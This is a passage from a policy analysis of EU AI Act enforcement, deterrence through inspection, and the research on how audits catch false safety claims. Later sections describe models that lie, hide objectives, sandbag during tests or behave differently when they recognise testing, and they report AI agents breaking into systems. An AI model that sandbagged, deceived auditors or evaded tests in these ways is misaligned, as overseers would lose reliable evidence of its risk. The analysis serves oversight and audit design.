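| Exemption | Checking that it removes or delays | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one | External tests before release, free access for evaluators afterwards, six-monthly updates | Benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's, and no known difference that would materially raise the risk |
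| The developer can't find a qualified evaluator | External tests before release | An early search, and allowance for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| The model report is late | The AI Office may wait up to 15 business days for the test results | The AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, and gets an interim report |
| National security law requires redactions | The AI Office doesn't see the redacted parts | The law must apply to the developer |
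| The developer is a small or medium-sized company | Some detail in the model report | Only as far as its size and capacity make necessary |

The exemption for similar models is sensible in principle, because testing another minor version of a chatbot adds little. The earlier model must normally have been through the Code's full process. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the earlier model, even if no outsider ever tested it, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. This exception has limited importance because the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of mid-2025 and can't count as similar to them.

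Gradual drift is a bigger worry, because the Code lets developers disregard minor gains in capability and doesn't clearly stop them from using an exempted model as the reference for the next one. After ten successive models, each scoring one point more than the last, the newest could be ten points above the only one that an outsider had tested. The AI Office could notice this, because each report must justify the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find a new reference or complete the tests it skipped, and may have released another model by then.

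A developer could abuse the second exemption by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The developer must explain in its report why it found no evaluator, but the Code sets no minimum for the extra caution required when the test is missing. The simpler first draft asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester, as The Decoder reported.

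### Deadlines for incidents

The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

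The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. California and New York don't require any follow-up.

The second category is also wider than any in the American laws. SB 53 may not require any report when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, while the Code requires one within five days if the breach is serious. The Code doesn't require separate reports on near misses, but a report on a serious incident must mention any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it.

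### The powers held in reserve

Suppose a developer claims in a report that its filters stop 97 of every 100 dangerous requests, and the AI Office doubts it. The Office could start with an informal discussion, which the law calls a structured dialogue. The next step is a formal request for documents or other information, which the European Commission's *Article 91* obliges the developer to supply. The request must include a reason, a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. If the developer doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the developer for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

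If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the filters itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the access it demands can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and can go beyond what the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for their tests.

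This is deeper technical access than an Illinois auditor can clearly demand, but it covers less of the company. The AI Office can interview staff and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Mondaq lists no such power for investigating the models themselves. An evaluation could therefore show that the filters stop only 80 requests in 100, but might not show who at the company knew this.

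Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024). In urgent cases, such as an imminent danger of serious harm to health, it can order interim measures on preliminary evidence, before it opens formal proceedings. It could use these measures to stop a release, but not to retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law gives officials such a power.

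Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

### Signing the Code, or not

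Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties, though following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory skips a promised external test, the Commission would still have to establish a breach of the Act, whereas a Californian developer that breaks its own framework has automatically broken the law.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta hasn't signed.

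The Commission's 2025 guidelines warn companies that have not signed the Code to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. They also say that the Commission may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. In practice the Code is the standard for everyone. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which Mätzler wrote as a representative of developers, describes the alternative to signing as "complying with its three chapters another way".

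The AI Act may require external evaluation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That goes further than Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't mention outsiders. Meta could argue that good internal tests are enough, and the Commission would have to show why they weren't.

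### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be a mistake, because Euractiv and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) both reported the requests on 26 August.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A smaller group, which included some developers of the most advanced models, got questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these didn't go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The questions covered:

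- how developers protect their models from theft, by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to external evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These subjects are well chosen because the Code leaves developers a lot of discretion over each. For example, it requires "adequate" access for evaluators, and the answers should show what each company takes "adequate" to mean.

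Little is known about the answers. Virkkunen said in early November that all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the replies, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. That was eleven weeks after the requests went out, and the Commission has announced no findings since. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and may open formal proceedings against both in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

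### Who would do the checking

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. A Commission official gave Soares similar figures, with 38 people in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If ten developers have models that need close attention, the safety team has fewer than four people for each. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wanted a team of 100.

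The scientific panel of 60 experts met on 9 October and is advising the AI Office on the agent incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a separate selection process. When it judges an outside expert's independence, it must consider any contract the expert had with a developer in at least the previous twelve months, which could rule out many of the people who know frontier models best.

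The Commission may be as short of equipment as it is of staff. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. It had no right to run such tests before August. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission can now insist on access, but asking for a model's weights would be reckless if it had nowhere safe to keep them.

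The AI Office is small, so it also depends on tips. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes an anonymous channel the office has opened for people who work with developers. Engineers and contractors can use it as well as safety staff, so it covers people whom SB 53's special protection leaves out. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints, but not anonymously. The general public has a separate complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A group like the Midas Project could write to the AI Office, but it couldn't use that tool to complain that a developer had ignored its own safety framework.

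### Can the threat of inspection replace audits?

Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and most people still pay. The same approach could work for AI if the penalty is large enough. The company with $20 billion in revenue could gain $30 million by skipping two weeks of promised tests. If the penalty were $600 million, the expected fine would exceed that gain once the chance of paying it rose above 5 per cent. If ten developers each release three major models a year, the Commission would need to evaluate only three of the 30 to give each model a 10 per cent chance of inspection. That seems feasible for a team of 38.

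The Commission can also target its checks, because it has the unredacted frameworks and the test results. An order to withdraw a model could cost a company more than a fine. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, a month without sales there would cost it about $330 million. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

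The expected fine is smaller under less generous assumptions. Suppose an evaluation has only a 50% chance of revealing the skipped tests, and the fine is $150 million, a quarter of the maximum. If the Commission evaluates three of the 30 models a year, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.5 × $150 million = $7.5 million, which is less than a provider saves by skipping the tests. The Commission would have to evaluate 12 models a year to remove that incentive, which its present staff probably couldn't do.

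Large penalties are also politically difficult for the EU. President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July. A developer might reasonably guess that the Commission will hesitate before recalling an American model.

A threat also works poorly against mistakes. It gives a developer reason to keep its promises and look harder for problems, but it can't reveal a flaw the developer has missed. Virkkunen has said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. A routine audit might find such problems even if nobody suspects them.

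If the Commission had more staff and a working test environment, the threat of an evaluation could probably replace routine checks on whether the few leading developers keep their written promises. The threat isn't yet a substitute for audits, because no developer has seen the Commission carry out an evaluation under its new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". That six-month period ends at the start of February 2027.

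## How does weaker checking change the risk that remains?

Weaker checking leaves more false safety claims uncorrected, so more risk remains than the developer has stated. How much more depends on how often safety claims are false and how dangerous the AI model is when they are. A short formula separates these two factors. Nobody has measured its inputs for a real developer, so the figures in the examples are illustrative.

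### A formula for residual risk

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards work. Let p0 be the yearly chance of a catastrophe if the claim is true, and p1 the chance if it is false. Let q be the chance that the claim is false, and d the chance that checking finds a false claim and gets the problem corrected. The residual risk is then

p0 + q(1 − d)(p1 − p0)

The middle part, q(1 − d), is the chance that the claim is false and stays uncorrected. With p0 = 0.1%, p1 = 1% and q = 20%, the residual risk is 0.28% a year if nobody checks. The townspeople faced the same risk from the chlorine tank whose valve they had never seen. The table shows how the residual risk changes with q and d.

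| Chance that the claim is false (q) | No checking (d = 0) | Light checking (d = 0.3) | Deep checking (d = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.118% | 0.113% | 0.102% |
| 20% | 0.280% | 0.226% | 0.118% |
| 50% | 0.550% | 0.415% | 0.145% |

Checking never takes the risk below p0, because confirming that a safeguard works as claimed doesn't make it stronger. Teichmann similarly points out that a company can comply fully with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and still leave some risk. Only better safeguards, or a decision not to release the model, can reduce p0.

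Checking matters most when claims are often false. Deep checking removes about 0.4 percentage points of risk when half of all claims are false, but less than 0.02 points when only 2% are. An unchecked developer whose claims are false 2% of the time leaves the same risk, 0.118%, as a deeply checked developer whose claims are false 20% of the time. This is a good reason to check reliable developers less, but only after checking them long enough to learn that they are reliable.

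The differences look small because they cover one developer for one year. For ten developers over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11% with deep checking, 20% with light checking and 24% with none, assuming q is 20% and the risks are independent.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to scientific reports on possible disasters. In its example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

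The same thing happens when an AI developer claims to be very safe. If p0 is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, and p1 and q stay the same, the unchecked risk is about 0.2%, or 200 times what the developer claims. Even with deep checking, the risk is about 21 times the claimed figure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong, so a very low estimate needs more checking than a higher one.

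### How claims go wrong, and what checkers find

A developer could make its own estimate of q. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to the argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, and expresses confidence in the conclusion as a probability. A developer that published 80% confidence would be publishing a q of 20%. The figure would also help the developer find the doubts that matter most, but it would still be the developer's judgement of its own work.

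Error rates in other fields give some reason to doubt very low estimates of how often AI safety claims are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. AI safety claims could be more or less reliable, but it would be surprising if a young field were wrong less than 1% of the time.

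Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the problem and its calculations. Suppose a developer claims that its AI model can't help a novice make a pathogen. The theory is that test scores predict what the AI model could do for a real user, the model of the problem is the set of laboratory tasks, and the calculation is the scoring. If the theory has a 95% chance of being sound, the model of the problem 90% and the calculation 99%, the whole argument has about an 85% chance of being sound.

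An auditor who only rescored the answers could at best remove the 1% chance of a scoring error. That would reduce q from about 15.4% to 14.5%, so d would be only about 6%. To do much better, the auditor would have to check whether these were the right tasks.

The number of things an auditor examines also limits d. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a company with 20 controls, of which the auditor inspects eight. If the auditor has an 80% chance of noticing a defect in a control they inspect, the chance of catching any particular defect is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Over three annual audits, that chance rises to about 69%. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting help more than extra auditors.

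The three-year figure assumes that the defect stays in place and that the auditor makes a new selection each time. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a defect could appear, do harm and disappear between two audits. The developer also has to fix what the auditor finds. If auditors find 90% of false claims but the developer corrects only half of those, d is 0.45.

### The inspection game

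So far q has been fixed, but a developer can choose to break a promise, and the prospect of inspection may affect that choice. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) treats offenders as ordinary decision-makers who break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. A more likely or more severe punishment should therefore reduce offending, and a government with few inspectors can partly compensate with larger fines. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity.

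An inspection game adds an inspector who can't check everything. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, traces serious work on such games to studies of arms control in the early 1960s. In the basic version, a developer gains G from a breach that nobody detects, perhaps by skipping tests and releasing a model early. If an inspector looks, the developer forfeits that gain and loses F. With an inspection rate of r, the developer can expect

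(1 − r)G − rF

The expected profit from a breach is zero when r = G/(G + F) and negative when inspections are more frequent than that. The table uses a gain of $50 million and, for the EU, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Loss if inspected (F) | Where the figure comes from | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California's maximum, and the maximum for a first violation in New York and Illinois | 98% |
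| $3 million | New York's and Illinois's maximum for later violations | 94% |
| $150 million | A quarter of the EU maximum | 25% |
| $600 million | The EU maximum | 8% |

An 8% rate means evaluating about three of the 30 major models assumed earlier each year. But the maximum fine isn't automatic. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The rate needed in practice could therefore be closer to 25%.

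Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a developer up to the same maximum for refusing access to its model. Without this rule, a developer could limit its losses by hiding the evidence.

California has no routine inspections, so its inspection rate is far below 98%. Illinois has the same low fines as New York, according to Greenberg Traurig, but its annual audits nominally give it a 100% inspection rate, which is just enough to deter a first violation. If auditors miss one breach in 20, the effective rate falls to 95% and a first violation is profitable again.

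Even the 98% figure favors the American laws, because it assumes that the developer forfeits its gain. An inspector can prevent that gain by coming before the release, but not by coming six months later. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the penalty section bases the fine on the severity of the violation and doesn't mention the developer's profits. If the developer keeps its $50 million, a $1 million fine can't deter it even if every breach leads to a fine. A $600 million fine still can, as long as at least about 8.3% of breaches lead to one.

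A fine can also deter a breach without covering the harm. Suppose skipping the tests adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion disaster. The added expected harm is $90 million. If the chance of detection is 1 in 10, the fine would have to be $900 million for the developer's expected fine to equal that harm. The EU's maximum fine for this company is lower than that.

### Reputation, market access and liability

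A developer that breaks its promises can lose business as well as pay a fine. If news of the violation costs it $99 million in business on top of a $1 million fine, its total loss is $100 million, and the inspection rate needed to deter it falls from 98% with the fine alone to 33%.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) argues that an AI developer's customers, the companies that build products on its model, will pay more for a safer model because they bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. In the paper's analysis, competition among these companies generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. Audits and fines increase the investment further, though they reduce profits and may slow adoption. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement.

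Reputation deters developers less when enforcement is poor, because customers can only react to problems they learn about. California and New York keep incident reports confidential, which protects developers' reputations as well as their secrets. Customers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to strangers. For example, a bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but probably not for one that is less useful to terrorists.

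Losing market access is a more reliable threat. If the company in the table lost a month of EU sales (about $330 million) on top of a $150 million fine, the inspection rate needed would fall to about 9%.

Liability works differently, because the developer pays only if the disaster happens. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it. If it believes that skipping the tests raises the chance of one by 0.9 percentage points, skipping them adds $900 million to its expected losses, far more than the $50 million it would save. If it believes the increase is only 0.01 points, the added expected loss is $10 million and skipping the tests looks profitable. Liability therefore works worst on overconfident developers, who most need an outside check. It also can't make a company pay more than it owns, so if this developer caused a $1 trillion disaster, most of the losses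 would go uncompensated.

### Deterrence doesn't correct mistakes

A developer can make a false claim deliberately or by mistake, and the threat of a fine mainly affects deliberate ones. Suppose the 20% chance of a false claim is 8 percentage points from deliberate false claims and 12 from mistakes. If the Commission inspects 8% of models and the threat of a fine stops every deliberate false claim, q falls to 12%. Inspectors would still see only 8% of the mistakes, so d is at most 0.08 and the residual risk is about 0.2%.

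With no checking, the risk was 0.28%. Deep audits of every model would reduce it to about 0.11%, if they also stopped the deliberate breaches. The threat of inspection therefore provides a little under half of the benefit of universal deep audits, at a small fraction of the cost. That is good value for a regulator with few staff, but it leaves almost all the honest mistakes uncorrected. Article 101 allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a careful developer that makes an honest mistake may not face a fine.

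Avenhaus applies inspection games to ticket checks on public transport. Some passengers have a monthly ticket but leave it at home, and he finds that including them doesn't significantly change the results. Honest mistakes matter much more in safety tests of an AI model that can help make a pathogen, where they can be as dangerous as lies.

### Why inspectors may check too little

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. But an inspection system that works perfectly brings in no fines, because everybody buys a ticket. A regulator that deters cheating this well may look wasteful and lose its budget, after which cheating becomes worthwhile again.

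Tsebelis (1990) analyses crime as a game between potential offenders and the police, and finds that under a wide variety of conditions a heavier penalty has no effect on crime once both sides have adjusted. The police can check less when the penalty is higher, which cancels out the extra deterrence. If he is right, Europe's large fines could lead to fewer inspections instead of better behaviour.

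Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game between two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. At the point where neither gains by changing its behaviour, the share of good answers is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The solver's penalty affects only how often the auditor checks, so it isn't in the formula. If the auditor gains 10 points for a catch, loses 2 for each audit and loses 3 more for a false alarm, the share of good answers is 8/13, or 62%. Raising the reward for a catch to 40 points increases that share to 88%.

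Agarwal and colleagues also trained a small language model to write code while a program kept adjusting both sides' rewards. This reduced hallucinations (confident but false answers) by up to 52%. The experiment is weak evidence about companies and regulators, but the formula is a useful warning. If the AI Office's staff get little credit for finding a breach and a lot of trouble for a false accusation, they will probably inspect too little, whatever the maximum fine.

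A regulator can avoid this by committing in advance. In another of Avenhaus's games, the inspector always checks, and credibly announces how strict the test will be and so how many false alarms it will tolerate. If the test is strict enough, the other side's best response is to comply. The Commission could likewise announce that it will evaluate at least three randomly chosen models a year, and report each year that it has done so. Developers would then have less reason to count on its reluctance.

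### What clean tests can rule out

Inspectors and developers both rely on tests, but even a perfect result can only put an upper bound on the failure rate, at a given level of confidence. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time somebody tries to defeat it. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean trials a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

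This is useful for common events, such as a filter failing to stop a dangerous request, but even then the bound may not be reassuring. If a filter passes 3,000 trials and then receives 100,000 dangerous requests a year, the trial result is compatible with 100 of them getting through each year.

Catastrophes are too rare for the 3/n rule to be much use. If one trial is one developer operating for one year, it would take about 3,000 clean developer-years to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1%. Ten developers with clean records for ten years would provide 100, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. So testers measure something more frequent, such as filter failures, and infer the chance of a catastrophe from that. The 3/n rule can't show whether that inference is sound.

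The rule also requires independent trials. If a tester writes 30 attacks and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 trials may provide little more information than 30 trials, which give a bound of about 10%.

An audit's findings also depend on conditions staying the same, but users and developers keep changing them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

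The hardest problem is a model that can recognise a test. Avenhaus suspects that Munich's inspections earned too little partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before the check began. If an AI model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, no number of trials can show how it behaves in real use. Testers usually don't know what share of tests a model recognises, so they can't correct the bound.

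### Errors that developers and auditors share

The residual-risk formula simplifies by treating a claim as either true or false, although a safeguard can work partly or against only some attackers. It also treats d as a property of the auditor, although d depends on how the developer went wrong.

An audit helps most if it doesn't repeat the developer's mistakes. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about science, where a new argument reduces the chance of an undetected flaw if it is independent of the old one. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of false claims when using different methods from the developer's. If half of all false claims come from a faulty benchmark that both of them trust, the auditor catches none of those and 90% of the rest. The share of false claims caught, d, is then 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the residual risk is about 0.2% instead of 0.118%.

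Neither party would notice, because their results would agree. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the developer's choices. This would help, though in a small field the auditor and the developer may have learned their methods from the same people.

### When a weak audit gives false assurance

The more likely an auditor is to find a problem, the more a clean audit report should reduce doubt. Suppose 20% of claims are false and auditors never raise a false alarm. If an auditor detects 90% of false claims, a clean report reduces the chance that a claim is false from 20% to about 2%. If the auditor detects only 30%, the chance falls only to about 15%. Readers who treat both reports as a pass will place far too much trust in the weaker audit.

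Misplaced trust in an audit can increase the risk. In the original example, a light audit reduces the yearly risk from 0.28% to 0.226%. If hospitals, banks and power companies use the model more widely because of the report, and the risk grows in proportion to use, a 24% increase in use cancels out the benefit. After a deep audit, use would have to more than double to do the same. A regulator that becomes less vigilant because an audit exists could do similar damage.

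Developers can also weaken an audit by choosing who does it. Suppose a developer with a false claim can hire three auditors in turn, each with an independent 60% chance of finding the problem, and publish only a clean report. The developer has a 78% chance of getting a clean report from at least one of them. This lowers d from 0.6 to about 0.22, and the published report doesn't mention the other audits. A duty to disclose every audit a developer commissions, including those it ends early, would remove most of this advantage.

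A light audit still reduces risk if people understand how little it covers. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and level of assurance, so that a customer can tell a few weeks of testing from a full investigation. An estimate of how often the auditor's methods find deliberately planted faults would be even more useful, because it would give readers a measured value for d.

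## What do light checks miss that deeper ones find?

Whether an auditor catches a false safety claim depends on how much they can see, how much testing they can do and whether they have an incentive to tell the truth. Researchers have run experiments on all three. Most used small classifiers, open language models or Indian factories, so applying the results to frontier developers requires some argument.

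### Trading access for data

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could make up for shallow access with more data or more computing power. Their stand-in for the auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns one audit task from examples. They varied:

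- the probe's access to the model, from its final answer, through the probabilities behind that answer, to the numbers in its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output);
- the data, meaning how many of the model's responses the probe had to work with;
- the computing power, measured by the size of the probe.

They did this for three audit tasks and ran each combination 64 times.

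Deeper access helped least with estimating a fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues tested this on 1,650 small classifiers, programs that each give a yes-or-no answer from five inputs. If a classifier approves 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another, its fairness gap is 10 percentage points. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the data from 4 answers to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 points, while deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3. The gap is the difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, so an auditor who can collect plenty of answers has little need to look inside the classifier.

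Access mattered far more for detecting manipulated evidence. In this task, an imaginary developer sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitute inputs that closely resembled the real ones but that the model answered the opposite way with similar confidence. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

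With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe's score stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. On average across the different amounts of both, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had the model's confidence score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input. The resulting average of about 0.69 is still poor, though it includes probes that had only one query per model to learn from. More data stopped helping at around 100 queries per model.

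The researchers also tested a less careful form of cheating, in which the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite answer and ignored the confidence score. An auditor could detect almost every swap from that score alone. A light check can therefore catch a careless developer but miss one who knows what the auditor will examine.

### Catching a language model in a lie

The third task used four language models that anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing collection. In each one, a model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and then said whether a simple statement was true, for example that Bishkek is a city. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction, and had to distinguish lies from honest replies. The table gives the average scores for the largest probe.

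| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The text and a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and the next five added very little. This could matter in negotiations, because a developer might agree to reveal one layer but not the whole model. Computing power made little difference: with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035.

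On average, thirty times as much data did not make up for the missing layers. With 3,000 transcripts and none of those layers, the score was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 transcripts and one of the layers. The results varied widely between models, however. The extra data scored higher on Mistral's model (0.88 against 0.85), the same on Google's Gemma, and much lower on Qwen (0.88 against 0.98). A regulator who studied only one model could badly misjudge how much access auditors need for another.

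All these scores come from testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained to detect. An auditor looking for catastrophic risk is unlikely to have thousands of labelled examples of the exact deception they fear. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on new kinds of lie.

In one of the new kinds of lie, a user announced a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge, and the model chose a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The lie does no harm there, but a model that did the same in a safety test would seem less dangerous than it is. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. For Llama, full access did worse than word probabilities alone, which scored 0.57. More training data also slightly lowered the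 average score across the new lies when the probes had access to hidden layers. The probes had probably learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie instead of something common to lying.

The exact scores probably won't carry over to frontier models. The classifiers are tiny, the transcripts come from a benchmark, and a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. None of the tasks measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control. The experiment also leaves out internal records and interviews, which auditors get at the higher assurance levels.

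From a comparison between tasks, Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. The Illinois law is far less specific, granting auditors only "materials".

### Hidden objectives and hidden abilities

A model may also have an objective the auditor hasn't been told about. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in which teams looked for such a hidden objective. Access to the model's weights and training data was enough to find it, but the team limited to the public interface did not. A single game can't fully separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without it.

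Auditors with inside access can also fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In the study, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests, and another team tried to identify those two. After up to 160 hours of work with access to the models' internals, the second team judged only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging.

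The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models themselves. They still judged only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance. But training did bring out the full ability of every model that had been hiding it. It sometimes improved the models that weren't hiding anything too, which is why the auditors couldn't tell the two kinds apart. That may not matter much to a regulator, because what a model can do matters more than whether it was hiding the ability. An auditor who can only send questions and read the answers can't train the model to find out.

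The game may have been unusually hard, because the first team was trying to fool the auditors. It also involved only a few models, all built from the same one. Taylor and colleagues accept that a model that learned in some other way to hide its abilities might be easier or harder to catch.

Outside evaluation is especially weak when a model can recognise a test. Outside evaluators usually have little time, a special account and prepared tasks, all of which may look unlike ordinary use. If the model is more careful under those conditions, they measure the careful behaviour and have nothing to compare it with. An auditor who can read records of real use can at least check whether the model behaves the same way with customers. That comparison won't reveal a dangerous ability that no customer has yet tried to use, but it can show that the test results are not typical.

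### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access achieves little if auditors don't report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors could enter factories and sample the smoke, but many still sent the regulator false readings.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire and pay a private auditor every year. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about $480 per audit on average, while proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

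Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the incentives. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which ran for two years:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work;
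- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

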